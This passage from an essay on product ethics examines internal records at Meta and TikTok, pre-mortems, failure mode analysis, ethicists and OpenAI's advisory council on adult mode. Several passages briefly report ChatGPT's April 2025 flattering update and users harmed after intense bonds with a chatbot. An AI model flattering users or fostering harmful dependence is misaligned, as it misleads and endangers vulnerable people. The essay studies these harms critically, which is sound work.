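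These employees had plainly noticed the harm, and they weren't excusing it. They thought the people above them had ruled out the obvious remedy, though one employee believed it would do little damage to the company's main metrics. Lack of power describes their situation well. It also describes that of the well-being staff, if Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, is right. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Meta had moved nine employees to its well-being team in 2019. Béjar called the team "tragically understaffed" and said its members were often moved to other priorities, California Insider reports.

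Other messages show people avoiding knowledge they would have had to act on. When Meta employees were drafting a question about users' ages in 2020, one understood that they couldn't ask whether someone was under 13, because the company would then have to delete the account. Béjar testified in August 2026 that the attitude at Instagram was "Don't ask, don't tell", according to Fortune (2026). Meta says users must be at least 13. Whoever gave the instruction not to ask knew what the answer might be, so ethical fading is a poor explanation for that instruction. It could still describe a new employee who copied the approved list of ages.

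### TikTok's records

In 2024, reporters discovered that they could read the blacked-out passages of Kentucky's complaint against TikTok by copying and pasting them. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), published by the American public broadcaster NPR, describes about 30 pages of this material. Most of it is the state's summaries of TikTok's internal studies and messages, so readers see many of the documents as the plaintiff describes them.

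TikTok tested a tool that sent teenagers a reminder after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the tests, average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company released and publicised the tool. The documents show that TikTok judged it by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily users and retention. Kentucky alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue.

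Measuring success by good press could have caused some ethical fading, because a fall of 1.5 minutes then doesn't count as a failure, and nobody needs to ask about the teenagers who are still on the app 47 minutes after the reminder. Fading explains the project manager's remark less well, since people don't usually deny a goal unless they know that someone might expect it. The remark may also be innocent if the tool was meant to give users a choice rather than change what they chose, though TikTok should then have measured whether teenagers felt more in control. An executive more bluntly described a similar feature, videos that suggest taking a break, as a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

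TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also said the company had introduced its default time limits voluntarily.

Instagram had a similar feature, introduced in 2021 to help teenagers manage their time. Mosseri testified that its uptake was lower than he had hoped, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The "take a break" reminder has been on by default for teenagers since Meta launched separate teen accounts in 2024. When a prosecutor pressed Mosseri on how few had used the reminder at first, he answered that Meta launches many safety features and tries to improve them over time, according to Fortune (2026). Mosseri presented as diligence much the same facts that the joke about 30 tools presented as evasion.

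One TikTok record, a confidential document from 2023, remains under a court seal. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reports that TikTok created a control group by switching off a safeguard for 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. The safeguard was meant to break up long runs of harmful videos. In January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned a 16-year-old to the group, and he died by suicide within a month. His feed had contained thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide.

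Comparing users with and without a safeguard is the normal way to learn whether it works, and a team could argue that withholding an unproven feature is no worse than not having built it yet. Medical researchers run trials on the same reasoning, but they ask for consent and stop when the harm becomes clear. The document also gives a different purpose for withholding the safeguard, describing the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics. This reverses the usual role of a guardrail metric, because it protects growth from a safety feature.

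The authors mention safety, so they hadn't lost sight of it by 2023. But they were writing after the boy's death, and may have described a trade-off as carefully balanced when nobody had considered it at the start of the test. The document also can't show that the safeguard would have saved him. TikTok said it was "deeply committed" to its users' safety and that it invests heavily in detecting and removing harmful content.

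Safety staff elsewhere in the company were looking for this kind of harm. They had opened test accounts to see how quickly the feed turned dark, and one employee's feed did so in 20 minutes, which left the employee sadder. Duffy reports for CNN that an unsealed video shows current and former employees raising concerns about the algorithm's effect on young people's mental health. So the safety staff may have lacked power, while the people who ran the control group for the same feed may have been morally disengaged.

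### What court documents can show about motives

Plaintiffs' lawyers choose which company documents the public reads, and they choose those that help their case. Norring's packet contains, by its own description, "just a small fraction" of the documents now public. Even an accurate quotation can change in meaning when lawyers trim it. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges that TikTok knows its "younger users" regulate themselves poorly and "do not have executive function to control their screen time". In the fuller version that Allyn and colleagues quote, that last phrase is about minors, and the writer adds that young adults do have this ability. The small change from minors to younger users widens the group. In the next paragraph, the state alleges that TikTok won't sacrifice profit for its users' well-being. This is the lawyers' conclusion about a motive, and they give no document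 number for it.

Short fragments usually allow more than one reading. The ones below come from Norring's packet, and the readings are suggestions.

| What employees wrote | A damaging reading | A more innocent reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2017: night-time notifications as a "solution" for raising teenagers' use | Fading, since lost sleep doesn't come into it | One item in a brainstorm that someone later rejected |
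| Meta, 2020: whether "we're creating addicts or facilitating them" | Disengagement, by shrinking Meta's part in the harm | A sincere attempt to work out cause and effect |
| YouTube: limiting autoplay at night could save sleep | The company knew and did nothing | Research meant to support a change |
| TikTok: less personalised feeds for vulnerable users might reduce advertising revenue | The company put money before vulnerable users | An analyst listed the costs, as analysts do |

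A bigger problem is that people leave no record of harm they don't notice. Suppose 100 launches harmed users. In 70 of them nobody thought about the harm, in 20 someone objected and was overruled, and in 10 the team discussed the harm and explained it away. Lawyers who search the company's messages for words such as "addicted" will find only the 30 launches where someone mentioned the harm, and miss the 70 that involved ethical fading. They will also miss the harmful features that objectors stopped, because nobody sues over a feature that never shipped. Court records therefore make ethical fading look rarer than it is, and objectors less effective than they are.

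Hindsight also distorts the record. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the ending they had been given as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. OpenAI wrote that, "looking back", its testers' doubts "were hinting at something important". The employees who described the HH decision to reporters in November 2025 also knew how it had turned out. The messages in the Slack channel would be much better evidence than either account, because they are dated and the people writing them didn't yet know the outcome.

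A court or regulator with access to a company's whole archive could reduce these problems by sampling launches at random, including harmless ones and ones the company cancelled. Readers who didn't know which launches had hurt anyone would record whether each team mentioned a possible harm, who mentioned it, and what reply they got. If warnings were nearly as common before harmless launches as before harmful ones, the warning about HH would look less damning.

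## Pre-mortems: imagining the failure before launch

The OpenAI testers who thought the April 2025 update "felt" slightly off had to volunteer that doubt late in a launch that other people wanted. In a pre-mortem, everyone on the team raises doubts earlier, by assuming that the project has already failed and writing down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for projects in general, and nearly all the experiments on it have used students, online volunteers or engineers outside AI.

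### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a short meeting at the start of a project:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
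3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
4. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

People write before anyone speaks, so the first speaker can't set the subject for the rest. The project manager, who has the most at stake, goes first and has to name a weakness before anyone junior does.

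In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for planning military air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a man who had said nothing in the long kick-off meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops people had in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein chose the example, so it can't show how often pre-mortems work, but it does show that the man and the developers had kept useful knowledge from each other.

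In a worksheet from MITRE (2019), an American research organisation, the team lists the causes of the imagined failure and then asks whether achieving its current goals would have prevented it. This added question suits engagement-driven products because they make money from use, so achieving the team's goals may be what causes the failure.

### A pre-mortem for a companion app

Suppose the companion app is about to add a feature that messages users after three days away. The companion will write, "I keep wondering how you are." The growth staff expect this to bring back a fifth of absent users within a week. The leader opens the pre-mortem by saying, "It's a year from now. The messages brought back as many people as we hoped, but last week we switched them off because they had harmed some of those people. What happened?"

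| What someone writes | What the team does about it |
| --- | --- |
| "People came back because they thought they'd hurt its feelings." | Design change: remove any wording that suggests the companion minds the absence |
| "She had quit on purpose, and we kept writing until she gave in." | Design change: send one message, ask whether the user wants more, and treat silence as no |
| "Her husband read it on her lock screen." | Design change: show a neutral notification without the companion's words |
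| "We counted every return as a win, even when people then stayed up all night." | Measure: add a guardrail metric for long sessions after midnight, compared with absent users who got no message |
| "We wrote to people who had left in the middle of a crisis." | Reason not to launch until the team can recognise these users and leave them out |

To gauge the last reason, suppose the feature wrote to 50,000 absent users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the same rate held for the absent users, about 75 of them would show such signs. If software recognised four in five of those, the other 15 would still get the message. The real number could be higher, since people in a crisis may be more likely than others to stop using an app. The team might reasonably decide not to write to absent users at all, because it doesn't know enough about why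 they left.

MITRE's question is awkward for this team because in three of the five reasons (the guilt, the woman who had quit, and the sleepless nights), the message did what the growth staff wanted. Better execution would make those harms more common, so the team has to change the goal. It could, for example, count a return only if the user says a week later that they are glad they came back.

### Why objecting costs less

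A pre-mortem mainly counters ethical fading and silence. In an ordinary launch meeting, harm comes up only if someone raises it, and that person is then holding everyone up. A pre-mortem requires everyone to write down reasons for failure, so nobody can leave the task to a colleague, and anyone who writes nothing looks unhelpful.

A pre-mortem lowers the personal loss an engineer can expect from speaking up. If it cut the expected loss for the engineer on a visa from $6,000 to $500, objecting would need only a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 60%. But the exercise doesn't directly change the chance that managers will listen.

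A pre-mortem probably does less to counter moral disengagement. The leader's announcement rules out the excuse that nothing bad will happen, but people can still blame the imagined failure on someone else.

### Experiments on pre-mortems

Klein supports the method with a single experiment, published by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989, and misreports it. He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Other writers often repeat this as a gain in accuracy. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experimenters counted reasons but did not assess their quality. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. A team might therefore list thirteen reasons instead of ten, but the extra three would not necessarily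 be useful.

*Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) measured the quality of ideas as well as their number. In the experiment, 64 people with an average of 20 years in business wrote plans for two fictional companies. Each person planned for one company in the usual way and for the other by looking back from an imagined future. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements looking back and 13.5 looking forward. Two retired planning executives rated the statements and found no difference in average quality. Looking back also didn't help people think of conditions to monitor (2.5 against 2.6), which is discouraging for a team that needs new measures of harm. However, the imagined futures were all successes, so the experiment didn't test looking back from a failure, as people do in a pre-mortem.

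Later experiments tested the whole exercise. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak using one of five approaches. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing either pros and cons or cons alone. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for a security breach.

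Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and these experiments couldn't show that because nobody carried out the plans. In the 2010 experiment, the pre-mortem group also regained the most confidence once the students had thought of solutions. The companion team might feel much better about its message after rewording it, whether or not the new wording helps anyone.

The best test used a case with a known outcome. Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or pre-mortems. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Judges who didn't know which technique a team had used scored the results. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They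 were also better at finding the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the case. But only about ten teams used each technique. The results also may not carry over to companion apps, because some users would be better off if the message failed, whereas a navy wants its torpedo to work as designed.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), the largest study, is less encouraging. It reports four experiments with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more to improve their results. The participants worked alone on their own goals, whereas a colleague in a meeting might challenge a weak excuse. Still,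 a product team can easily blame outsiders, for example by writing "Users ignored the settings." A leader could require that every reason involve something the team did or failed to do.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers had a slower and more thorough method long before Klein's article. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is common in aerospace and car making, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, describe how it works. A team from several professions maps a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability. The scores, often from 1 to 10, give a number for ranking the failures:

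risk priority number = severity × probability × difficulty of detection.

In the companion app, a message to someone in crisis might score 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 180. A message that arrives twice might score 2, 8 and 2, which multiply to 32. But if the team trusts its software to spot every crisis and scores difficulty of detection as 1, the crisis message's total falls to 20, and the duplicate message becomes the more urgent problem. The formula also treats rankings as quantities, although a severity of 10 doesn't mean five times as bad as a severity of 2.

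FMEA goes through every step, so it can catch faults in dull parts of a process that nobody in a pre-mortem would think to mention. But its results depend heavily on who does it. In a British study published in 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams separately analyse how staff used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, but they agreed on few of the possible failures. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, notes that the teams also differed on severity. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared the teams' findings with the hospitals' incident reports and found that the teams had left out missed doses, the failure staff reported most often.

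The problem isn't confined to these two teams, which are a very small sample. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that hospitals had described benefits from analysing hazards in advance, while researchers had found some of the methods unreliable.

Disagreement between teams can at least help estimate how many harms both missed. Suppose two groups at the companion-app company each list 20 harms, and only five appear on both lists. The second group found a quarter of the first group's harms. If it also found a quarter of all harms, the total is 80, and the two lists together contain only 35. This estimate assumes that every harm is equally easy to spot. In practice, both groups will list the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher. A company could make the same estimate by running its pre-mortem with two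 groups in separate rooms.

FMEA has a more basic weakness when applied to engagement features. Teams use it to find steps that go wrong, but when a message persuades a lonely person to come back, every step has worked as intended. The team would also have to map what the user does after returning, both that night and over the following week.

### Developers who imagined being patients

No published trial appears to have tested pre-mortems with AI product teams. The closest experiment asked developers to imagine themselves as patients. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who built machine-learning tools for American health care and put them in five groups of four. In a 90-minute online session, each group planned three projects about people at risk of diabetes and wrote its ideas on virtual sticky notes. The instructions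 barely mentioned ethics. The third project repeated the second, except that the developers now imagined being patients of the health system that would use their tool.

| Task | Notes | How to frame the problem | Other people's concerns | Social and ethical issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan a research project | 153 | 68.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Design a tool for a health system | 138 | 67.4% | 15.9% | 7.2% |
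| Design the same tool as one of its patients | 79 | 22.8% | 65.8% | 29.1% |

The developers wrote far fewer notes in the third task, which could inflate the percentages, but the number of notes on social and ethical issues also rose, from 10 to 23. Ten developers spoke as people the tool might affect in the third task, compared with only one in the first two. One gave a fair description of ethical fading, saying that after a couple of months on a problem, "I kinda forget about some human aspects of it".

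The size of the change is harder to interpret. Every group did the tasks in the same order, so by the third they had written down most of the technical points and may have moved on to what was left. A comparison group that repeated the second task without taking the role of patients would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. The groups were also more or less prompted to comment on patients. Den Braven and colleagues used hypothetical projects and did no long-term follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether anyone later built anything differently.

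Imagining oneself as the user may also work less well for a companion app. Anyone can picture being a patient, but a sociable 30-year-old engineer who imagines getting the message after three days away may find it sweet and easy to ignore. One developer in the study saw this danger and wrote that they would pay extra attention to fairness and to "populations that are not similar to me". A product team could ask people who have stopped using a companion app how the message would have affected them.

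### Software that suggests harms

Researchers have also built tools that show a team what harms its product might cause, so that no employee has to be the first to mention them. Some use a language model to generate descriptions of who might be harmed and how. AHA!, for example, lists possible harms to different groups of people, and Farsight finds reports of past incidents involving products like the one a developer is building.

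Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) take the second approach further in *RiskLens*. They collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each with features such as field of use and target users. Their software ranks the incidents by how well their labels and descriptions match a new product's. It shows the team the top five, with an account of how something similar could happen and suggestions for preventing it.

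The judge preferred RiskLens's choice of incidents to a simpler system's in 86.2% of comparisons. But the judge was a language model, people checked only a sample, and RiskLens had learned what counts as relevant from GPT-4o's ratings. The figure therefore mostly reflects agreement between pieces of software. Comments from the 21 people who tried RiskLens were more useful, because they led the researchers to add 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. For the companion app's message, the fact that some recipients are in crisis matters more than the kind of model that writes the text. Even with better labels, such a tool can retrieve only harms that somebody noticed and reported, and news outlets rarely report a user's lost sleep.

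Other tools organise a discussion between people. *AI LEGO* (2025) gives colleagues who don't build models a checklist for each stage of development, along with personas representing the people affected. *AI Mismatches* (2025) recommends looking for harms before development begins, because some ideas are flawed before anyone writes any code. *ECHO* (2025) adds that companies commit resources as they go, which leaves less room for fundamental changes. That is a good reason to hold a pre-mortem at the planning stage, as Klein intended, rather than in the week of the launch, when the growth staff have already promised growth figures.

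*Making the Right Thing* (2025) proposes judging ideas on ethical and commercial criteria together. Teams would then discuss harm in the meeting where they choose what to build. But they could still let a large commercial gain outweigh a harm, much as a small fine led people in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment to treat pollution as a business decision.

### What happens to the list

Klein's examples of failure are a late business case, slow software and a project that lost support when the chief executive retired. The project suffers in all of them, but nobody outside the company gets hurt. If the leader of the companion team says only that the feature has failed, people will naturally write "Nobody opened the messages" or "Users got annoyed and deleted the app". Fixing those problems would make the messages better at bringing back the people they harm, so the leader's first sentence has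 to say that users were hurt.

Even a good list of possible harms doesn't require anyone to act. In Klein's procedure, the list goes to the project manager, who may have the most to lose from a delay. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) tells teams to list harms as exhaustively as possible, but acknowledges that it gives no explicit guidance on which ones call for a new design. A pre-mortem on OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably have put "flattery" on the list, but the testers still couldn't have blocked the launch. A company can make the list more binding by agreeing beforehand on what will delay a launch, such as any potentially fatal harm that the team has no way to detect. People will find it easier to agree on such a rule before they know whose feature it will delay.

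A written list also records what the company foresaw, and lawyers may not want such a record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in government, worried that the results would leak, or that participants would use the exercise to weaken a plan or delay the process. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may make people franker, but without a record nobody can check six months later whether the manager dealt with each reason people gave.

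No study found so far measures whether a pre-mortem reduces harm to users. A company could start by copying the torpedo experiment. It would give the original briefings for 20 past launches, half of which hurt users, to employees who don't know the results. Some groups would do a pre-mortem and others the company's usual review. The company would count how many of the actual harms each group predicted, and how often each group wanted to stop a launch that had done no harm.

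## Ethicists, outside advisers and assigned critics

In a pre-mortem, the people who build a product list the ways it might hurt someone, then give the list to a manager who wants to launch. A company can also assign the job of finding harm to someone who has no feature to ship. How much that person achieves depends largely on whom they report to and what they can block.

### Four arrangements

An embedded ethicist belongs to the product team, goes to its meetings and comments on designs while they are still changing. A red-team ethicist is assigned to find ways a product could wrong its users and argue those objections. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. An internal review board is a committee of employees that examines proposals from many teams. The members of an outside advisory council, often academics or clinicians, work elsewhere and meet with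 the company occasionally.

The table shows how each might handle the hypothetical companion app's message to people who have been away for three days. The terms are typical, but companies vary them.

| Arrangement | Answers to | Information that goes in | What comes out | Who may ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded ethicist | The product manager or a head of ethics | Early drafts, test results, the team's everyday talk | Suggestions, such as new wording | The product manager |
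| Red-team ethicist | Whoever ordered the attack | A working version of the feature | Examples of the message drawing back someone in distress | Whoever decides on the launch |
| Internal review board | Senior executives | The team's written proposal | Approval, refusal or conditions | Executives, and also the team if the board only advises |
| Outside advisory council | Nobody at the company, though the company picks the members | Briefings that the company prepares | Advice, usually in private | The company |

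The people who know most about a product tend to be the least independent. An ethicist who sits with the growth staff will hear about the message before anyone has written it, but needs their goodwill and may come to see absent users as they do. Council members can object without risking their main jobs, but they learn only what the company tells them, and a summary can leave out a great deal. In *Integrating ethics in AI development* (Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 41 experts on AI in health care, one expert warned that a system's overall score could look excellent while its errors fell on Black patients.

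A company can give outsiders real power. Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up, though it can reject the board's advice on policy.

### Ethics consultation in intensive care

Hospitals have used ethics consultants for decades, typically when a family wants to continue treatment that the doctors think only prolongs death, or the reverse. The consultant talks to both sides, sets out the choices and makes a recommendation that neither side has to follow.

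The largest randomised trial is *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues, 2003). It covered 551 patients in the adult intensive care units of seven American hospitals. A conflict over values had already arisen about each patient's treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to the offer of a consultation and 273 to usual care.

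Mortality did not differ between the groups. Among the patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent 2.95 fewer days in hospital, 1.44 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who gave an opinion, 87% said the consultations had helped.

Comparing only the patients who died is a little risky. Randomisation makes the full groups alike, but if the consultations had changed who died, the patients who died in each group might have differed from the start. The similar mortality makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a trial of this size could easily miss a five-percentage-point difference in mortality.

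A later trial brought the ethicist in earlier. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2014), Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and Jonsen studied 384 patients who had been in one hospital's intensive care unit for at least five days. A bioethicist became involved with about half of them, chosen at random, whether or not anyone had reported a conflict. They found no significant effect on length of stay or on the treatments they measured. Many of these patients presumably had no dispute to settle, so there was less for the ethicist to improve.

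Schildmann and colleagues found only four randomised trials, all in intensive care, when they reviewed the field for the medical evidence network Cochrane in *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (2019). They rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low. The 2003 result is therefore encouraging but far from settled, even for hospitals.

Hospital ethics consultation carries over to product teams only in part. A hospital consultant helps people settle a dispute they have already noticed. In a product team where ethical fading has occurred, there is no dispute, so nobody thinks to call the ethicist. The 2014 trial suggests that scheduled visits may not make up for this. In a hospital, the patient or a relative is also present and can refuse treatment, but the users whom a midnight notification will wake are not at the launch meeting.

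Consultation fits better where staff disagree and one side has less power. When OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to the April 2025 update, the people involved could have described the conflict. An outsider with the right to hear both sides might at least have turned "slightly off" into a clear statement of who could be hurt. The managers could still have gone ahead, as a family can reject a consultant's advice.

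### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A red-team ethicist starts disputes rather than waiting for them. Management researchers have studied a similar role, the devil's advocate, who attacks a plan regardless of their own opinion of it. Charles Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) pooled the experiments and found that people made better decisions when they received a plan with a critique than when they received an expert's plan alone. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

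Schwenk compared having an assigned critic with having none. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. Groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely held a minority view than when someone played devil's advocate. The researchers tried three versions of the devil's advocate role, and even an advocate whom the group knew to believe the argument helped less than a person who simply disagreed.

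A companion paper from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, offers a possible reason. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held. They could treat the criticism as an exercise and practise answering it. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar pattern among employees and managers. Real disagreement did more than an assigned advocate to make groups look for evidence against their preferred choice.

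The two sets of findings are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. But they pose a problem for a company that hires a red-team ethicist. Even if her objection to the companion app's message is sincere, colleagues may think she is objecting because she is paid to.

Colleagues who think so have a point, because an objection carries information only if the critic might not have made it. Suppose a share h of launches is seriously harmful, and the critic objects to a share s of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones. After an objection, the chance that the launch is harmful is

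h × s ÷ [h × s + (1 − h) × f].

Suppose 4 launches in 100 are harmful. If the critic has to object to every launch, an objection leaves the team's estimate of the chance of harm at 4%. If the critic is free to approve launches, and objects to 3 of the 4 harmful ones and 12 of the 96 harmless ones, an objection raises that estimate to 3 in 15, or 20%.

The company can therefore ask the red-team ethicist to make the most damaging case against the feature and, separately, to give an honest opinion on whether to launch it. It would record the opinions so people could see how often the ethicist approves.

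A critic's sincerity also matters less when the critic presents evidence rather than argument. A red-team ethicist can write to the companion app as a man who stopped using it after a breakdown, and show the team how the message affects the conversation. A growth manager can dismiss the ethicist's motives but still has to explain the transcript. The dissenters in Nemeth's experiments had only arguments, so the results may understate what a red-team ethicist can do.

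Companies could get some of the benefit more cheaply by finding employees who already doubt a feature and giving them time to make their case, though some of those employees would prefer not to be identified.

### Ethicists in technology companies

Research on ethicists in technology companies mostly describes their work and rarely measures its effect. *Owning Ethics* (2019), an early account by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, studied "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. It found that they worked within three assumptions of the industry: that talented engineers are the right people to judge hard questions, that technology can solve most problems, and that a company can do only as much good as the market allows.

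An ethics owner who wants to get anything done has to work within those assumptions. At the companion-app company, a better filter for messages to people in crisis would fit all three. A proposal to stop writing to absent users would conflict with the last, however good the ethicist's reasons. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed a few years later similarly found that help stopped when a launch was at risk.

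More recent proposals would involve ethicists from the start. McLennan and colleagues argued for this in *An Embedded Ethics Approach for AI Development* (2020). In *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2025), Willem and colleagues described methods ethicists have used inside health care AI projects, such as interviews with developers and workshops on bias. Both papers were written by people who do this work and believe in it. Neither paper compares projects that had an ethicist with similar ones that didn't, so they can't show whether involving ethicists made the products safer.

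An embedded ethicist would meet a wide range of attitudes. Weidener and Fischer (2024), in *Role of Ethics in Developing AI-Based Applications in Medicine*, examined interviews with seven German experts. Some thought ethics was fundamental, others cared more about performance, and some saw ethics as a possible obstacle to progress. The sample is too small to show how common each attitude is, and the researchers had originally held the interviews to plan teaching for medical students. Several of the 41 experts in Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues' study described a related tension between profit and the interests of patients. An ethicist can point out that tension, but joining the team doesn't remove it.

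The review board with the best published figures is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. It requires researchers seeking money from participating grant programmes to write down the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they have finished the process.

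In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of a review board that worked with a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. Only about 26 people answered, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research plan to an extra paragraph, and researchers might be just as willing to return to a board that asked little of them.

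Still, the design has two sensible features that a company could copy. The review comes before the work begins, when plans are easy to change, and researchers have to propose their own remedies, so they can't leave the whole problem to the panel. It would be harder for a company to give its board the same power to block a project. Stanford can withhold a grant without losing income, but a company whose board blocks the companion app's message loses the users that message would have brought back. If executives overrule the board a few times, its members will learn to approve what the executives want.

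### OpenAI's advisers and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its outside council on 14 October 2025. The council started with eight members, mostly specialists in psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use technology, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said the members would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council therefore had no power to block anything, and its members could have known that when they joined.

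Hours after the announcement, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not warned his employees, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The Journal also reported that the council unanimously opposed the plan, known as adult mode, when OpenAI briefed its members in January. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway.

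The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's software had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week. At that error rate, the software would classify as many as 12 million of them as adults. Even if only one in twenty of those sought erotic conversations, 600,000 teenagers a week could have had them.

OpenAI employees had also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and chatbots displacing real relationships, so ethical fading explains little here. Altman's answer, "We are not the elected moral police of the world", was a moral argument about adults' freedom, like those OpenAI staff had made to Gretchen Krueger years before. It doesn't cover minors, whom the company agreed it should keep out.

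OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, shortly after she raised concerns about adult mode. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and concerned an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her colleagues probably can't either. Whatever the real reason was, some of them may have become more careful about objecting, while a council member with a university post had much less to fear.

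OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March, after the Journal's article. It had already missed a December launch date and, earlier in March, had postponed the feature again to work on things that mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons for shelving it. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that engineers struggled to filter out. Staff questioned whether the feature served the company's mission. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive.

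Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios in *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) that he would look at the retreat first as "a pure business decision". OpenAI closed its video app Sora the same week, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid controversy.

The council's advice was clearly not enough by itself, because OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the council unanimously objected. The advice may still have helped, since investors who worry about a company's reputation will worry more when they read that its own experts predicted deaths. If it helped in this way, that was because somebody leaked it, not because of OpenAI's arrangements for the council.

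OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to what the advisers had worried about. As of early September 2026, the feature had no launch date and the old limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

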